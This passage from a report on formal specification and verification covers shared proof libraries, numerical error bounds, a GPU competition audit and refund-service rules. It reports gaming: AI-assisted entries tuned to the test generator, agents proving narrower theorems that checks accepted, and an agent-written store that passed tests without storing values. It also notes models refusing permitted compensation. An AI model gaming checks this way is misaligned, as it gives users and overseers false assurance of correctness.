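3. *Harvesting.* The agent combines the results from all tasks into one library, leaves out duplicates and merges functions that overlap.

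One task was to sort whole numbers by their last digit. The solution contained a function that inserts a number into a list at the position its last digit requires. In the second phase, the agent replaced the last digit with an arbitrary function, *key*, and the whole numbers with elements of any type. A theorem about the old function became:

for all key, x and ys: Perm(insertByKey(key, x, ys), x :: ys)

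Here `x :: ys` is the list `ys` with `x` in front. So the insertion doesn't lose or duplicate anything, whether it orders numbers by last digit or people by age. Lean checks that the original solution still works with the general version.

Harvesting also changes theorems. A solution to another task defined a function that lists the numbers from 0 to n and included a proof that the list contains no duplicates. The library already had a function that lists the numbers from l to r, so the agent discarded the narrower function and proved the theorem for the general one.

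The finished library has 1,609 definitions and 3,239 theorems, more than half of them about lists. Building it cost about $431 in model use, of which all but $62 went on solving the original tasks. Zhang and colleagues then gave three language models new tasks from three benchmarks, with 30 minutes for each. The models worked without a library, with the general library, or with the general library and a smaller one built from other tasks in the same benchmark. The table shows average success rates for the three models:

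| Benchmark | Test tasks | No library | General library | Both libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | 81 | 63.0% | 76.1% | 79.4% |
| FVAPPS | 100 | 56.7% | 66.7% | 72.0% |
| VeriContest | 100 | 69.3% | 76.3% | 84.0% |
| Average | | 63.0% | 73.0% | 78.5% |

The general library improved results for every model on every benchmark. Adding the second library helped in seven of the nine cases. In the other two, both on Verina, the models solved two fewer tasks, which may well be chance. Average time per task fell from 1,117 seconds to 970 with the general library and 805 with both. The cost of model use did not fall consistently, because library lookups also use tokens. For one model it rose by 18 to 58 percent.

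In one Verina task, the program removes one of several intervals so that the rest cover as much as possible. The model GLM 5.2 ran out of time on this task without a library, but finished in 213 seconds with both libraries. It used a function for the maximum of a list and two theorems about that function, all from a task about the number of chairs in a waiting room.

Zhang and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter, using GLM 5.2 on VeriContest:

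| Material available to the model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| Original solutions | 72% |
| Library without theorems | 75% |
| Library without code | 74% |
| Library without generalisation | 71% |
| Library without harvesting | 65% |
| Complete library | 85% |

Differences of two or three points mean little with 100 tasks, but the gap between 65 and 85 percent is large. The version without harvesting had almost three times as many declarations as the complete library, yet the model did no better with it than with no library. Correct theorems are evidently of little use as a collection until someone removes the duplicates and makes the rest fit together.

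In a further test on proof tasks from large software projects, Zhang and colleagues removed the human-written supporting theorems and used VeriBase to build a replacement from 183 tasks. On 100 other tasks, the average success rate rose from 56.3 to 77.0 percent. GLM 5.2 reached 81 percent, compared with 84 percent when it had the human-written theorems.

All these tasks came with specifications that the models could not change. VeriBase excludes from its library the definitions that express a task's requirements. The experiments therefore measure reuse of code and proofs, not how much work a library would save people who write specifications.

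### Libraries used for specifications

Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, propose a library for the part that VeriBase leaves out. They had spent $50 having AI agents design a fast key-value store, a simple database that stores a value under each key, from a description in ordinary language. The store was fast but lost some updates.

Their planned library, SpecLib, would describe such a store as a mathematical map from keys to values. One set of specifications would define what operations such as reading and writing do to the map, and another would define what users may observe when several operations run at once. A designer would choose from both sets, and an agent would combine the choices into one specification. But some combinations are impossible. For example, if the network between two copies of a database fails, the copies cannot both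 keep answering every request and always agree. The agent would have to recognise such conflicts, and doing so reliably is an open problem.

Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, have used shared specifications in practice. With Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, they verified 37 published algorithms, most of them about graphs, which are networks of points and connections. Their shared libraries contain the definitions that the specifications need. Suppose that a specification uses this one:

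Distance(G, s, t, d) holds if some path from s to t in the graph G has length d and no such path is shorter

It would suit Dijkstra's algorithm as well as the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths by a different method. Both are among the 37.

The libraries exist in two versions, one in Dafny for proofs and one in Python for tests. Before anyone attempts a proof, a Python version of the algorithm runs on random inputs, and the tests check its results against the definitions that the proof will use. If a correct algorithm fails, the specification may be too strict. For example, if someone defined a path as having at least one connection, the distance from a point to itself would not be 0, and a test with s = t would reveal the mistake. As with the TCP traces, such tests cannot reveal a specification that is too weak. The Python and Dafny definitions may also differ or contain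 the same mistake.

A person reviews each specification before the proof begins, and a tool then locks it. The tool also locks every library definition the specification depends on. Otherwise an agent could weaken the specification without changing its text, for example by changing Distance to accept any path.

The verified files contain more than 74,000 lines and 2,351 lemmas. The largest proof took 14 days from the first specification, and many others took one day. Some algorithms took more than three months, but those periods may include long pauses. The proofs also reused lemmas and techniques from one another. Wesselink and colleagues did not repeat the work without the shared libraries, so nobody knows how much time the libraries saved.

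### Choosing definitions that suit everyone

Mathematicians and programmers sometimes need different definitions of the same notion. In Mathlib, a set is infinite if it is not finite. A program that works with variable names needs more than this, because it must be able to produce a name that is not yet in use. CSLib therefore has its own definition, which requires a function *fresh* with

fresh(S) ∉ S for every finite set S.

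For the natural numbers, *fresh* can return one more than the largest element of S, or 0 if S is empty. CSLib connects the two definitions, so theorems about infinite sets remain available, but people have to maintain and understand a second definition.

A convenient definition can also surprise its users. In Lean, dividing a number by zero gives zero, so mathematicians don't have to prove in every formula that the divisor is not zero. If someone specifies the average of a list as its sum divided by its length, the average of an empty list is 0. A program that reported an average temperature of 0 degrees when it had no measurements would meet this specification. Mathlib's real numbers are exact, whereas most programs round their results, so numerical software needs further definitions.

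It is also hard to choose the right level of generality. Zheng and colleagues expect that theorems tied to one database design would not transfer to the next, and that very abstract theorems would leave most of the proof still to do. Girlando and Montesi addressed this problem by trying to derive particular logics from their framework and redesigning it whenever the derivation was awkward. This approach requires several real users, which a new library may not have.

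### When a library changes

Library developers rename theorems, generalise definitions and move files, and any of these changes can break projects that use the library. Lean itself changes too. When Zhang and colleagues moved the 500 tasks from large software projects to a common version of Lean, they could keep only 283.

Many projects protect themselves by fixing the versions they use. Reservoir, the catalogue of Lean packages, lists a proof of about 830,000 lines that specifies one version of Lean and one of Mathlib. The proof will keep working, but it misses later improvements. A Lean project can also use only one version of Mathlib at a time, so combining two proofs that require different versions means updating at least one. CSLib's developers run automatic tests to keep their library compatible with Mathlib.

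AI agents can do much of the updating, as they did when the xv6 proof moved to a corrected processor model. If a developer renames or removes a definition, Lean reports an error wherever a project used it, but a change in meaning may cause no error. Suppose a library changed Sorted to also accept descending lists. Proofs that a program's output is sorted might still pass or be easy to repair, but the theorems would no longer guarantee ascending order. The people who rely on them would have to notice the change and decide whether the new meaning is what they want.

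## Error bounds for numerical software

Programs that forecast the weather or train neural networks calculate with rounded numbers, so their specifications have to limit the error instead of demanding exact answers. Von Neumann and Goldstine published such limits for matrix inversion in 1947, and Turing followed in 1948. Textbooks now give error bounds for the standard methods of numerical linear algebra, which covers calculations on vectors and matrices.

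Formal libraries contain few results on the accuracy or convergence of numerical methods. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) searched several libraries by keyword. They found that 13 of about 182,000 theorems and lemmas in Mathlib concern these topics, as do 12 of 1,040 entries in Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs and 19 of 593 Rocq packages.

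### From one rounding to a bound

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, but three decimal digits are enough to show the problem:

(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00

1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01

With rounding to three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because 1.004 rounds to 1.00 both times. Adding the two 0.004s together first and then adding 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Fast programs often change the order of additions to keep many processors busy, so a specification that required either result would reject reasonable programs.

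Error analysis usually starts from a simple model of one operation:

fl(a + b) = (a + b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u

Here fl(a + b) is the computed sum, δ is its relative error, and u is the largest relative error that rounding can cause. With three decimal digits u is 0.005, and in single precision it is 2^−24. Subtraction, multiplication and division follow the same rule.

A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. With two entries there are three roundings:

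fl(x·y) = (x1·y1·(1 + δ1) + x2·y2·(1 + δ2))·(1 + δ3)

Each product goes through two roundings, so its relative change is at most (1 + u)^2 − 1. Kellison, Appel and colleagues, in *LAProof*, give a machine-checked proof for vectors of any length n. If no result is too small or too large for the format, their bound is

|fl(x·y) − x·y| ≤ h(n)·(|x1·y1| + … + |xn·yn|), where h(n) = (1 + u)^n − 1.

The error can still be large compared with the answer. In three-digit arithmetic, 1.01·1.01 − 1.02·1.00 gives 1.02 − 1.02 = 0, but the exact answer is 0.0001. The relative error is 100 percent, yet the program meets the bound, which is about 0.02 here.

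The bound holds for every order of addition, so many dot-product routines can share it as a specification. In the cost model, fitting it to a routine (*a*) mostly means stating the precision, and *b* is close to zero.

Someone still has to decide how strict the bound should be. Demmel, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS*, propose grades for programs that multiply two n × n matrices A and B. If E is the matrix of errors, the highest and lowest grades require:

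Grade A: |E| ≤ f(n)·ε·|A|·|B|, for every entry

Grade C: ‖E‖ ≤ f(n)·ε·‖A‖·‖B‖

|A| is the matrix A with every entry replaced by its absolute value, ‖A‖ is the largest of those values, and f(n) is a factor that grows with n. In single precision ε is 2^−23, about 0.00000012. Suppose A has 1,000,000 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and B has two 1s on its diagonal. Leaving out f(n), grade A allows an error of about 0.0000001 in the entry that should be 1, whereas grade C allows about 0.1. Strassen's method, which needs fewer multiplications for large matrices, reaches only grade C unless the program first rescales the matrices. That is enough for many uses, but not for a user who needs the small entries.

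### Two conditions for QR factorisation

QR factorisation, which programs use to fit curves to data, writes a matrix A as a product Q·R. Q is orthogonal, meaning that its columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. In summer 2026 GPU MODE, a community of programmers who write code for graphics processors, held competitions for fast linear algebra routines. Its QR checker required finite results and these two conditions:

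‖R − Q^T·A‖₁ ≤ 20·n·ε·‖A‖₁

‖Q^T·Q − I‖₁ ≤ 100·n·ε

A is an n × n matrix, Q^T is Q with rows and columns exchanged, and I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. For a matrix M, ‖M‖₁ is the largest sum of absolute values in any column. As before, ε is 2^−23. In exact arithmetic, both left-hand sides would be zero.

As with sorting, each condition is too weak alone. A program that returned zeros for Q and R would meet the first, and one that always returned I for Q would meet the second, whatever it returned for R. The specification must also constrain the shape of R, because otherwise Q = I and R = A would meet both conditions.

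The tolerances grow with n, as is usual in numerical analysis. The first rises from about 0.008 percent of ‖A‖₁ for n = 32 to about 1 percent for n = 4,096. To test how much error the tolerances allow, Fountoulakis and colleagues rounded the inputs from 24 significant bits to 8 before factoring them. The checker rejected all 300 results for n = 32 and n = 176, but only 49 of 450 for the three largest sizes. Even a proof that a program always meets these conditions would therefore guarantee little accuracy for large matrices.

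### The audit of the winning entries

The winning entry in the second QR competition ran 107 times as fast as the baseline, which calls NVIDIA's routine. Some participants built their entries with AI coding agents, and one of them made more than 1,500 submissions in two weeks. Every ranked entry passed all the accuracy tests.

Fountoulakis and colleagues ran the five leading entries on 1,050 further cases, 945 of them distinct. They used the organisers' own input generator and checker and kept the matrix sizes from the scored tests, varying the type of matrix and its numerical difficulty:

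| Entry | Failed cases | Matrix families with failures |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 155 | 9 of 10 |
| Second place | 46 | 2 of 10 |
| Third place | 327 | 9 of 10 |
| Fourth place | 3 | 1 of 10 |
| Fifth place | 357 | 10 of 10 |
| Baseline | 0 | 0 of 10 |

Some of the winner's failures were severe. When some columns of the matrix were combinations of others, it returned infinite or undefined values for every input of three sizes. The auditors did not repeat the failed QR runs, and they used a slightly newer version of PyTorch than the competition did. But the baseline passed every test in the same setup, and a failure on every input of one kind is unlikely to be an accident.

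Four of the five entries contained special code for matrices that the organisers' generator produces. In batches of 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, one entry checked four matrices and, if they matched a certain pattern, factored only 768 of the 1,024 columns. The fourth-place entry used its own fast methods for some inputs and a standard routine for others, and all three of its failures came from the fast methods.

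Demmel and colleagues describe a GPU competition for the same task in which some leading entries crashed on matrix sizes outside the test set. One entrant admitted that he had read neither the problem's specification nor the code a language model had written for him. Demmel and colleagues design their own tests so that a program can't recognise the difficult cases with little computation, but they have no proof that this works.

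### VSCL's chain of error bounds

Proofs could cover all inputs, but they need formal error bounds to build on. Fountoulakis and colleagues are collecting these in a Lean library, the Verified Scientific Computing Library (VSCL). It draws mainly on Higham's textbook *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms*, with selected material from all 28 chapters. It also covers parts of the first four chapters of LeVeque's book on finite-volume methods, which simulate flows and waves, and of Vershynin's book on high-dimensional probability. A few results come from each of two other books. In November 2026 the library had 1.7 million lines and about 48,000 theorems and lemmas.

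The theorem about matrix multiplication rests on a chain of simpler ones. In terms of h(n) from above, the argument runs as follows:

1. One addition has a relative error of at most u.
2. Adding n numbers takes n − 1 additions, so the relative change in each number is at most h(n − 1).
3. In a dot product each term also goes through a multiplication, which raises the limit to h(n).
4. Each entry of a matrix–vector product is a dot product, so the errors in A·x are at most h(n)·|A|·|x|.
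5. Each column of a matrix–matrix product is a matrix–vector product, so the errors in A·B are at most h(n)·|A|·|B|.

The last line has the same form as Demmel's grade A. A longer chain, with fourteen direct dependencies, leads from the rounding of a square root to an error bound for solving equations by QR factorization.

Fountoulakis and colleagues estimate that selected results from an advanced book take two to three months of agent work. With their six subscriptions, that costs $2,400 to $3,600, not counting human supervision and review. They also did one run through a paid API, and at that run's rate, a month of continuous use would cost about $70,000.

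### How agents review the statements

AI agents write the statements in VSCL as well as the proofs. They begin by listing a chapter's claims, and other agents look for omissions, so that nobody can quietly drop a difficult theorem. One agent then writes a claim in Lean, before anyone attempts a proof. Reviewing agents compare it with the book by asking two questions:

- Does the Lean statement imply the book's claim?
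- Does the book's claim imply the Lean statement?

For some claims, another agent also translates the Lean text back into prose without seeing the book, and a different agent compares the two versions. Once the statement is approved, the proving agent may not change it or its definitions. If a printed claim is false, the library records a counterexample and a separate corrected theorem.

The two questions come from *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026), in which agents formalised a textbook on differential equations. One theorem in the book concerns matrices of any size n, but the agents proved seven separate theorems, for n = 1 to 7. These follow from the book's theorem but do not imply it. Lean accepted them, and it also accepted formalisations elsewhere that added assumptions the book does not make or defined only one of three quantities.

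Meek and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and two of them checked 20 of its verdicts. They agreed with all ten approvals and eight of the ten rejections. This is encouraging, but if a quarter of all approvals were wrong, a sample of ten would still contain no mistakes about one time in eighteen. VSCL uses different agents and a different procedure, so its error rate could be higher or lower.

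Lean cannot check either question, because the book's claim is in ordinary language. The answers are the agents' judgements, and several agents can make the same mistake. Suppose a book limits the relative error of a computed value c to 1 percent:

|c − x| / |x| ≤ 0.01

Lean defines division by zero as zero, so the formula also holds when the exact value x is 0, even if c is 1,000. A mathematician takes for granted that x is not zero, and if the author and all the reviewers did the same, they would agree on a specification that permits any answer when x is 0.

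Experts therefore still need to look at the statements that matter most. To make this easier, Fountoulakis and colleagues published the statements of 35 results, based on a survey of randomised linear algebra, separately from the proofs. For one result, they note that the survey omits a step the algorithm needs for its error bound to hold.

### The reuse experiment

Fountoulakis and colleagues also tested whether VSCL saves work on new proofs. A language model extracted 60 statements from 54 research papers on topics in Higham's book. For each statement, the model counted the library results that would help substantially, excluding elementary facts and anything readily available in Mathlib. An agent based on GPT-6 Sol then tried to prove each statement three times with the library and three times without it.

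All 360 attempts succeeded, so the comparison concerns only cost. The table shows how access to the library changed the averages:

| Applicable library results | Tasks | Time | Tokens | Lines of Lean written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | +2.6% | +10.5% | +1.8% |
| One | 20 | −56.8% | −38.8% | −41.7% |
| Two or more | 10 | −61.8% | −56.7% | −59.1% |

The agent spent tokens searching the library even when the library held nothing useful. Statements with no applicable library result are also the most common kind in research papers, according to Fountoulakis and colleagues, so the average saving on a typical paper is probably smaller than in the last two rows.

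As with VeriBase, the experiment measured proof reuse. The agent received every statement already written, with definitions deliberately independent of VSCL. It remains unknown how much human work the library would save in writing and checking specifications.

### Underflow, overflow and compiled code

VSCL's theorems assume the simple model of rounding, which fails when results are very small or very large. In single precision, 2^−100 · 2^−100 should be 2^−200, but the result underflows to zero because the format has no number that small. The relative error is then 100 percent, far above u. Similarly, 2^100 · 2^100 overflows to infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN, "not a number". Anyone applying a VSCL theorem to a program must first show that none of this can happen.

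Other libraries fill some of these gaps. LAProof, written in Rocq, adds a term for underflow:

fl(a·b) = a·b·(1 + δ) + η, with |δ| ≤ u and a tiny limit on |η|

In the underflow example, δ is 0 and η is −2^−200. Most of the theorems assume that no overflow occurs, but for matrix–vector products Kellison and colleagues also prove that a condition on the inputs prevents overflow. In double precision, with up to a million columns, the condition holds if no entry exceeds about 10^151 in absolute value. They also prove that a C program for sparse matrices, which have mostly zero entries, performs the calculation that their error bound describes. According to Rocq Prover's *package rocq-laproof*, version 2.0 covers C programs for dense matrices too.

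VCFloat2, also in Rocq, calculates bounds automatically for individual formulas. Appel and Kellison (2024), in *VCFloat2*, use a formula from the simulation of a spring:

x + h·(v + (h/2)·(3 − x)), with h = 1/32

VCFloat2 proves that the single-precision rounding error is below one in four million when x is between 2 and 4 and v is between −2 and 2. LAProof uses the same definitions of floating-point numbers, but its bounds are proved by hand because they have to hold for vectors of any length.

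*FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) describes the arithmetic itself, defining many number formats in Lean down to the last bit, including infinities, NaN and the difference between 0 and −0. It proves that each basic operation on ordinary binary formats has an error of at most half the gap between neighbouring numbers, as long as the result is finite. More than 102 million comparisons with a standard test program found no differences. Fountoulakis and colleagues note that a later version also proves the simple rounding model for four common formats. That would be a natural foundation for VSCL, but they have not yet connected the two.

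| | VSCL | FloatLib | LAProof | VCFloat2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error bounds for | Many numerical methods | Single operations | Basic vector and matrix operations | Formulas with given input ranges |
| Underflow | Assumed absent | Modelled | Included in the bounds | Included in the bounds |
| Overflow | Assumed absent | Modelled | Limits on inputs rule it out for matrix–vector products | Input ranges must rule it out |
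| Link to programs | None yet | Lean functions | C programs | C programs, with a separate tool |

None of the four connects its bounds to a compiled GPU program like the competition entries. Manufacturers do not always disclose how their matrix hardware rounds intermediate results, and compilers can also change the arithmetic. For example, many processors can multiply and add in one operation that rounds only once. George and colleagues calculate a·x − 1 in a 24-bit format, with a = 1 + 2^−9 and x = 1 − 2^−9. Separate operations round a·x to 1 and return 0, whereas the combined operation returns the exact answer, −2^−18, so a proof about one does not automatically apply to the other.

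A program can also check each answer at run time. For QR, it could evaluate the two conditions on every result and call a slower routine if either fails. This needs no proof about the fast code, but the check takes time and has its own rounding errors, which someone has to bound.

Fountoulakis and colleagues propose a system called VERNA to connect VSCL with real programs. It would identify the algorithm and arithmetic that a program uses, check the program's errors on difficult inputs against the matching bounds, and issue a record of the results. A program could be rejected for exceeding a proved bound, but staying within it would not be enough for acceptance, because worst-case bounds are often much larger than the errors of a good program. So far they have published only the goal and an outline, and have left the design to a later paper.

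## Ordinary applications and the rules that only they have

Mathematicians agree on what a QR factorisation is, so a specification only has to state how much error to allow. Most of the software that shops, airlines and hospitals use has no such agreed definition. A refund program, for example, should do whatever the business wants, and usually nobody has written that down in full.

### A refund service, clause by clause

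Suppose an online shop wants a program for refunds. The manager explains that customers can get their money back within 30 days and that large refunds need approval. An engineer might formalise this by saying that user u may receive the amount x for order o on day t if all of these conditions hold:

buyer(o) = u

t − delivered(o) ≤ 30

refunded(o) + x ≤ paid(o)

x ≤ 500 ∨ Approved(o, x)

Here refunded(o) is the amount the shop has already paid back for the order, and Approved(o, x) holds if a manager has agreed to the refund. Shared specifications can cover much of the machinery behind these lines, but the manager still has a lot to decide:

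| Part of the service | What a shared specification can require | What the shop has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Nobody gets into an account without its password | Whether someone who received the item as a gift may claim |
| Database | Simultaneous requests don't corrupt the records | Whether two identical requests are a double click or two returned items |
| Money | The shares of a divided sum add up to the total | Whether to refund the delivery charge |
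| Dates | The number of days between two dates is correct | Whether the 30 days run from order or delivery |
| Approval | Only users with the role of manager can approve | Which refunds are large, and who is a manager |

In the cost model, everything in the right-hand column belongs to *b*, the program-specific specification.

Even a shared specification for money arithmetic leaves some choices to the shop. If the shop takes $10 off an order of three equal items, three shares of $3.33 add up to only $9.99. The specification can require shares in whole cents that add up to the total and differ by at most one cent, which gives $3.34, $3.33 and $3.33. If the customer then returns one item, the refund depends on which share of the discount that item received, and the shop has to decide how to assign the shares.

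The approval rule has a more serious problem. A customer with a $900 order can ask for $450 twice, and neither request needs approval. Changing the last condition to

refunded(o) + x ≤ 500 ∨ Approved(o, x)

prevents this. But now a customer who has received $450 for a coat needs a manager's approval to return a $60 scarf from the same order. Only the shop can say which version it wants.

Policies written for human staff have similar gaps. τ²-bench, a test for AI customer-service agents, includes one policy for an airline and one for a shop. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides the airline policy into 43 requirements and the shop policy into 28. One of the shop's requirements is that a refund must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found 15 places in the airline policy and 2 in the shop policy where a competent employee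 could defend more than one action. For example, the airline allows a compensation certificate "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a booking. Three AI models refused certificates to passengers who had done neither. The benchmark's expected answer was to give one, and the models matched it once in 24 attempts.

Another airline rule forbids changing the flights on the cheapest tickets, and another lets any passenger pay for a better cabin. The policy doesn't say whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. When the benchmark's maintainers revised their tasks, they left the policy unchanged and made the expected answer yes in one task and no in another. Neither of the shop's two ambiguities affected any result, because the shop's software settled them. For instance, the software rejects any further change to an order once an agent has modified it.

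Making a rule precise can also change it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) discusses the rule that an agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Software could instead enforce a rule that blocks compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation", but then a customer who wrote "I want compensation" would not get any.

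### The requirement gap and the model gap

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, offer a framework for such failures. A proof shows that a program meets its stated requirements in every environment that an assumed model allows. The people responsible for the program want acceptable behaviour in the real world, which may differ in two ways:

- The *requirement gap* is the difference between the stated requirements and what these people intend.
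- The *model gap* is the difference between the assumed environment and the real one.

The split refund is an example of a requirement gap. A model gap would arise if the engineer assumed that the payment provider always answers. But the answer can get lost after the provider has sent the money. If the service then tries again, the customer receives the refund twice, even though the program is correct under the engineer's assumption.

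Their main example comes from the same group's earlier paper, *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents wrote key-value stores and tried to make them as fast as possible on standard benchmarks. After about 12 rounds without progress, one store became six times as fast. A surprised reviewer read the code and found that it no longer stored the values. The benchmark computes each value from its key and a small seed, so the program kept a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value at every read. It passed all the correctness tests. Krentsel and colleagues see both gaps here. Nobody had stated that the store must preserve arbitrary values, and the benchmark's values were predictable, whereas real ones may not be.

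They add that a machine-checked proof would not have closed either gap. That is true of a proof that assumes the benchmark's values, but any attempt to prove that this program met a shared specification of key-value stores would have failed. The usual specification requires, for every key k and every value v, that a read of k returns v if v was the last value written there. The program could not meet this requirement, because a 16-byte seed can distinguish at most 2^128 values and there are 2^800 possible values of 100 bytes.

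Other faults in the same project depended on information that no general definition contains. When the specification allowed 8 GB of memory, one program used all 8 GB while idle and ran out within 30 seconds, because handling requests takes memory too. Another used each key directly as a position in an array, which works only if the keys are whole numbers with few gaps. Liu and colleagues note that this is a legitimate optimisation if the real keys will always be like that. Otherwise the store would return wrong data.

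Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed in an open, changing world. People often recognise bad behaviour more easily than they can state the rule against it, and they learn what they want by using the program. For example, a shop owner may realise only after an agent has paid the first four-figure refund that large refunds should need human approval. Certification is possible for a narrow, fixed task. If all anyone wants from an 8-bit adder is that it returns (x + y) mod 256 for each of the 65,536 pairs of inputs, the requirement and the model are complete. Both would have to be extended if its speed or power consumption also mattered.

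### Four conditions that make the gaps easier to narrow

According to Krentsel and colleagues, any one of these conditions helps:

- *An authoritative document fixes what people intend.* The requirement gap narrows because the intent is explicit. People can still translate the document into the wrong formal statement.
- *A stable formal interface bounds the relevant part of the world.* An instruction set, for example, defines what software can observe of a processor's function, so the model has little to leave out. It does not cover heat, power consumption or manufacturing defects.
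- *An existing program shows the desired behaviour.* It embodies earlier decisions about interfaces and unusual cases, so nobody has to reconstruct them from an incomplete description.
- *Developers can learn a faithful model of the world from data.* Models trained on video and interaction can simulate surroundings for robots, for instance. Someone then has to check the learned model against reality.

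The refund service meets these conditions only in part. The payment provider documents its interface, but the shop's written policy is incomplete. The shop may also have an old program or records of past refunds, but records alone do not determine a rule. If every past refund was below $100 and the shop paid them all without approval, the records are consistent with requiring approval above $100, above $500 or never.

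### Crashes, memory errors and simultaneous requests

Proving only generic properties, such as SafeJIT's theorem or the timing condition for ciphers, avoids the need for program-specific rules but can miss serious errors. For example, a refund service that never crashes may still reject every request or pay every customer twice.

Another generic property is the absence of memory errors. According to *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), automated tools are good at finding these errors because a program that writes past the end of a buffer is wrong whatever its purpose, and a tool can detect the write as it happens. But whether one user may read another's record depends on a policy that the code does not contain. The paper cites a project in which about fifty partners used Claude Mythos to find more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Most of the ones Anthropic described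 in detail were memory errors.

The usual generic requirement for simultaneous requests is serialisability, which means that the result must be the same as if the requests had run one after another in some order. Suppose a customer paid $100 and sends two refund requests for $60 at the same moment. Without serialisability, both may read refunded(o) = 0 and pass the check, and the shop pays $120. With it, the second request to run reads refunded(o) = 60, and the service rejects it because 60 + 60 is more than 100.

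This works only because the program checks the total. Without that check, the shop would pay $120 in either order, and the program would still be serialisable. Serialisability also doesn't determine which request should succeed when the customer asks for $60 and $70 at once. Someone must also decide how to handle the double click in the table, because a program that drops duplicates would refund only one mug to a customer who returned two identical ones.

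### An old program as the specification

When a developer makes a program faster or translates it into another language, the old version can serve as the specification:

for every input x: New(x) = Old(x)

When there is a reference implementation, nobody has to explain what the program is for. Krentsel and colleagues note that if developers only test the two versions against each other and no test stores a 4 MB value, the behaviour for such values remains unchecked.

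Requiring equality also preserves old faults. Suppose the old refund program counts the 30 days from the order date, although the shop promises 30 days from delivery. A new version that corrects this mistake fails the proof, so the developers would have to list the intended differences, and this list is a program-specific specification. They also have to decide what counts as output. Two versions may pay the same refunds but write different log entries, and a faster version must be allowed to differ in timing.

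When a C program is translated, there may be no result to preserve on some inputs, because the old program's behaviour on them is undefined. Lahiri argues that translators need to formalise what the old code was meant to do. He cites a system whose translations became considerably more accurate when a model first wrote informal specifications of the source code.

The drawback of this method is its large trusted base. The old program may have a hundred thousand lines that nobody has ever checked against what the business wants.

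### Cedar

A domain language fixes what a whole class of rules has in common and leaves each application to write the rest. Amazon's Cedar is a language for access policies, the rules about who may do what. Programmers often put these checks in the application's code, where it is easy to drop a "not" or nest conditions wrongly, as Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, point out. With Cedar, the application sends each request q to an engine, which consults separate policies. Each policy permits or forbids certain requests, and the engine combines them like this:

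Allowed(q) if at least one permit policy matches q and no forbid policy does

The refund shop could write one policy that permits users to claim refunds on orders they placed, and another that forbids refunds above $500 without a manager's approval. A request that no policy covers is denied.

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, used 1,673 lines of Lean to write a formal version of the engine and of the tool that checks policies for errors. They proved several properties for all possible policies, including that the order of the policies does not affect the decision. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs. The production code, in Rust, is about nine times as long. The team compares it with the Lean version on millions of random inputs, and these and related tests found 21 more bugs. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* objects that linking the two versions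 by testing only changes what has to be trusted.

Cedar can also compare two sets of policies on every possible request. Cutler and colleagues describe a to-do list application with a policy that forbids interns to create lists. Someone rewrites the policy and accidentally also stops interns from viewing their own lists. A solver finds the difference and returns a specific intern and request as a counterexample. The old policies act as a reference implementation, and the application's owner decides whether the change is acceptable.

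Each application still has to supply its own policies and a schema, which lists its types of users, objects and actions. In AutoCedar, a person or a language model approves small pieces of the requirements one by one. The system combines these into a target, a model writes the policy, and Cedar's tools check the policy against the target. Vatsa and colleagues tested the system on 200 cases with reference policies, using the same model with and without it:

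| Method | Policies that permit exactly the same requests as the reference |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 132 (66.0%) |
| AutoCedar | 178 (89.0%) |

In 19 other cases, AutoCedar returned a policy that passed its own checks but did not match the reference, so the approved target must have been wrong or too loose.

In one of their examples, a musician shares an album and says that band members may download its tracks. If the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", members of any band can download them. If it also records which band made the album, only that band's members can. Vatsa and colleagues note that no later check can reveal the wrong reading, because all the checks use the schema's vocabulary.

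Cedar makes access rules shorter and easier to review, but it does not supply them. It only decides whether to allow a request, so the shop needs other code and another specification to calculate the refund.

### Catalogues of application concepts

Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, argues that applications share much more of what they do. He divides applications into *concepts*, units of functionality that users recognise, such as commenting, upvoting or logging in. Meng and Jackson (2025) observe in *What You See Is What It Does* that the same concepts occur in nearly identical form in many applications. A comment works much the same way whether it is about a news article or a product.

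Meng, Namazov and colleagues (2026), in *Making Software Meaningful*, describe the current form of the idea. A concept consists of actions and the facts they depend on or change. In simplified form, the login concept has these two actions:

- *register(n, p)* requires that no user has the name n. It creates a user u and records the facts username(u, n) and password(u, p).
- *login(n, p)* requires a user u for whom username(u, n) and password(u, p) hold, and returns u.

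Concepts never refer to each other. Separate rules called synchronizations connect them, for example:

when someone comments on a post, where a is the post's author, then notify a

For the refund shop, a refunding concept could guarantee that total refunds never exceed what the customer paid. A synchronization would contain the shop's own rule, such as paying a requested refund if the order arrived at most 30 days ago and the amount is at most $500. The concept would be part of *S* and the synchronization part of *b*. Meng and Jackson acknowledge this division. The rule that only a post's author may delete it, for instance, depends on how the application combines logging in with posting, so it is not a property of any single concept.

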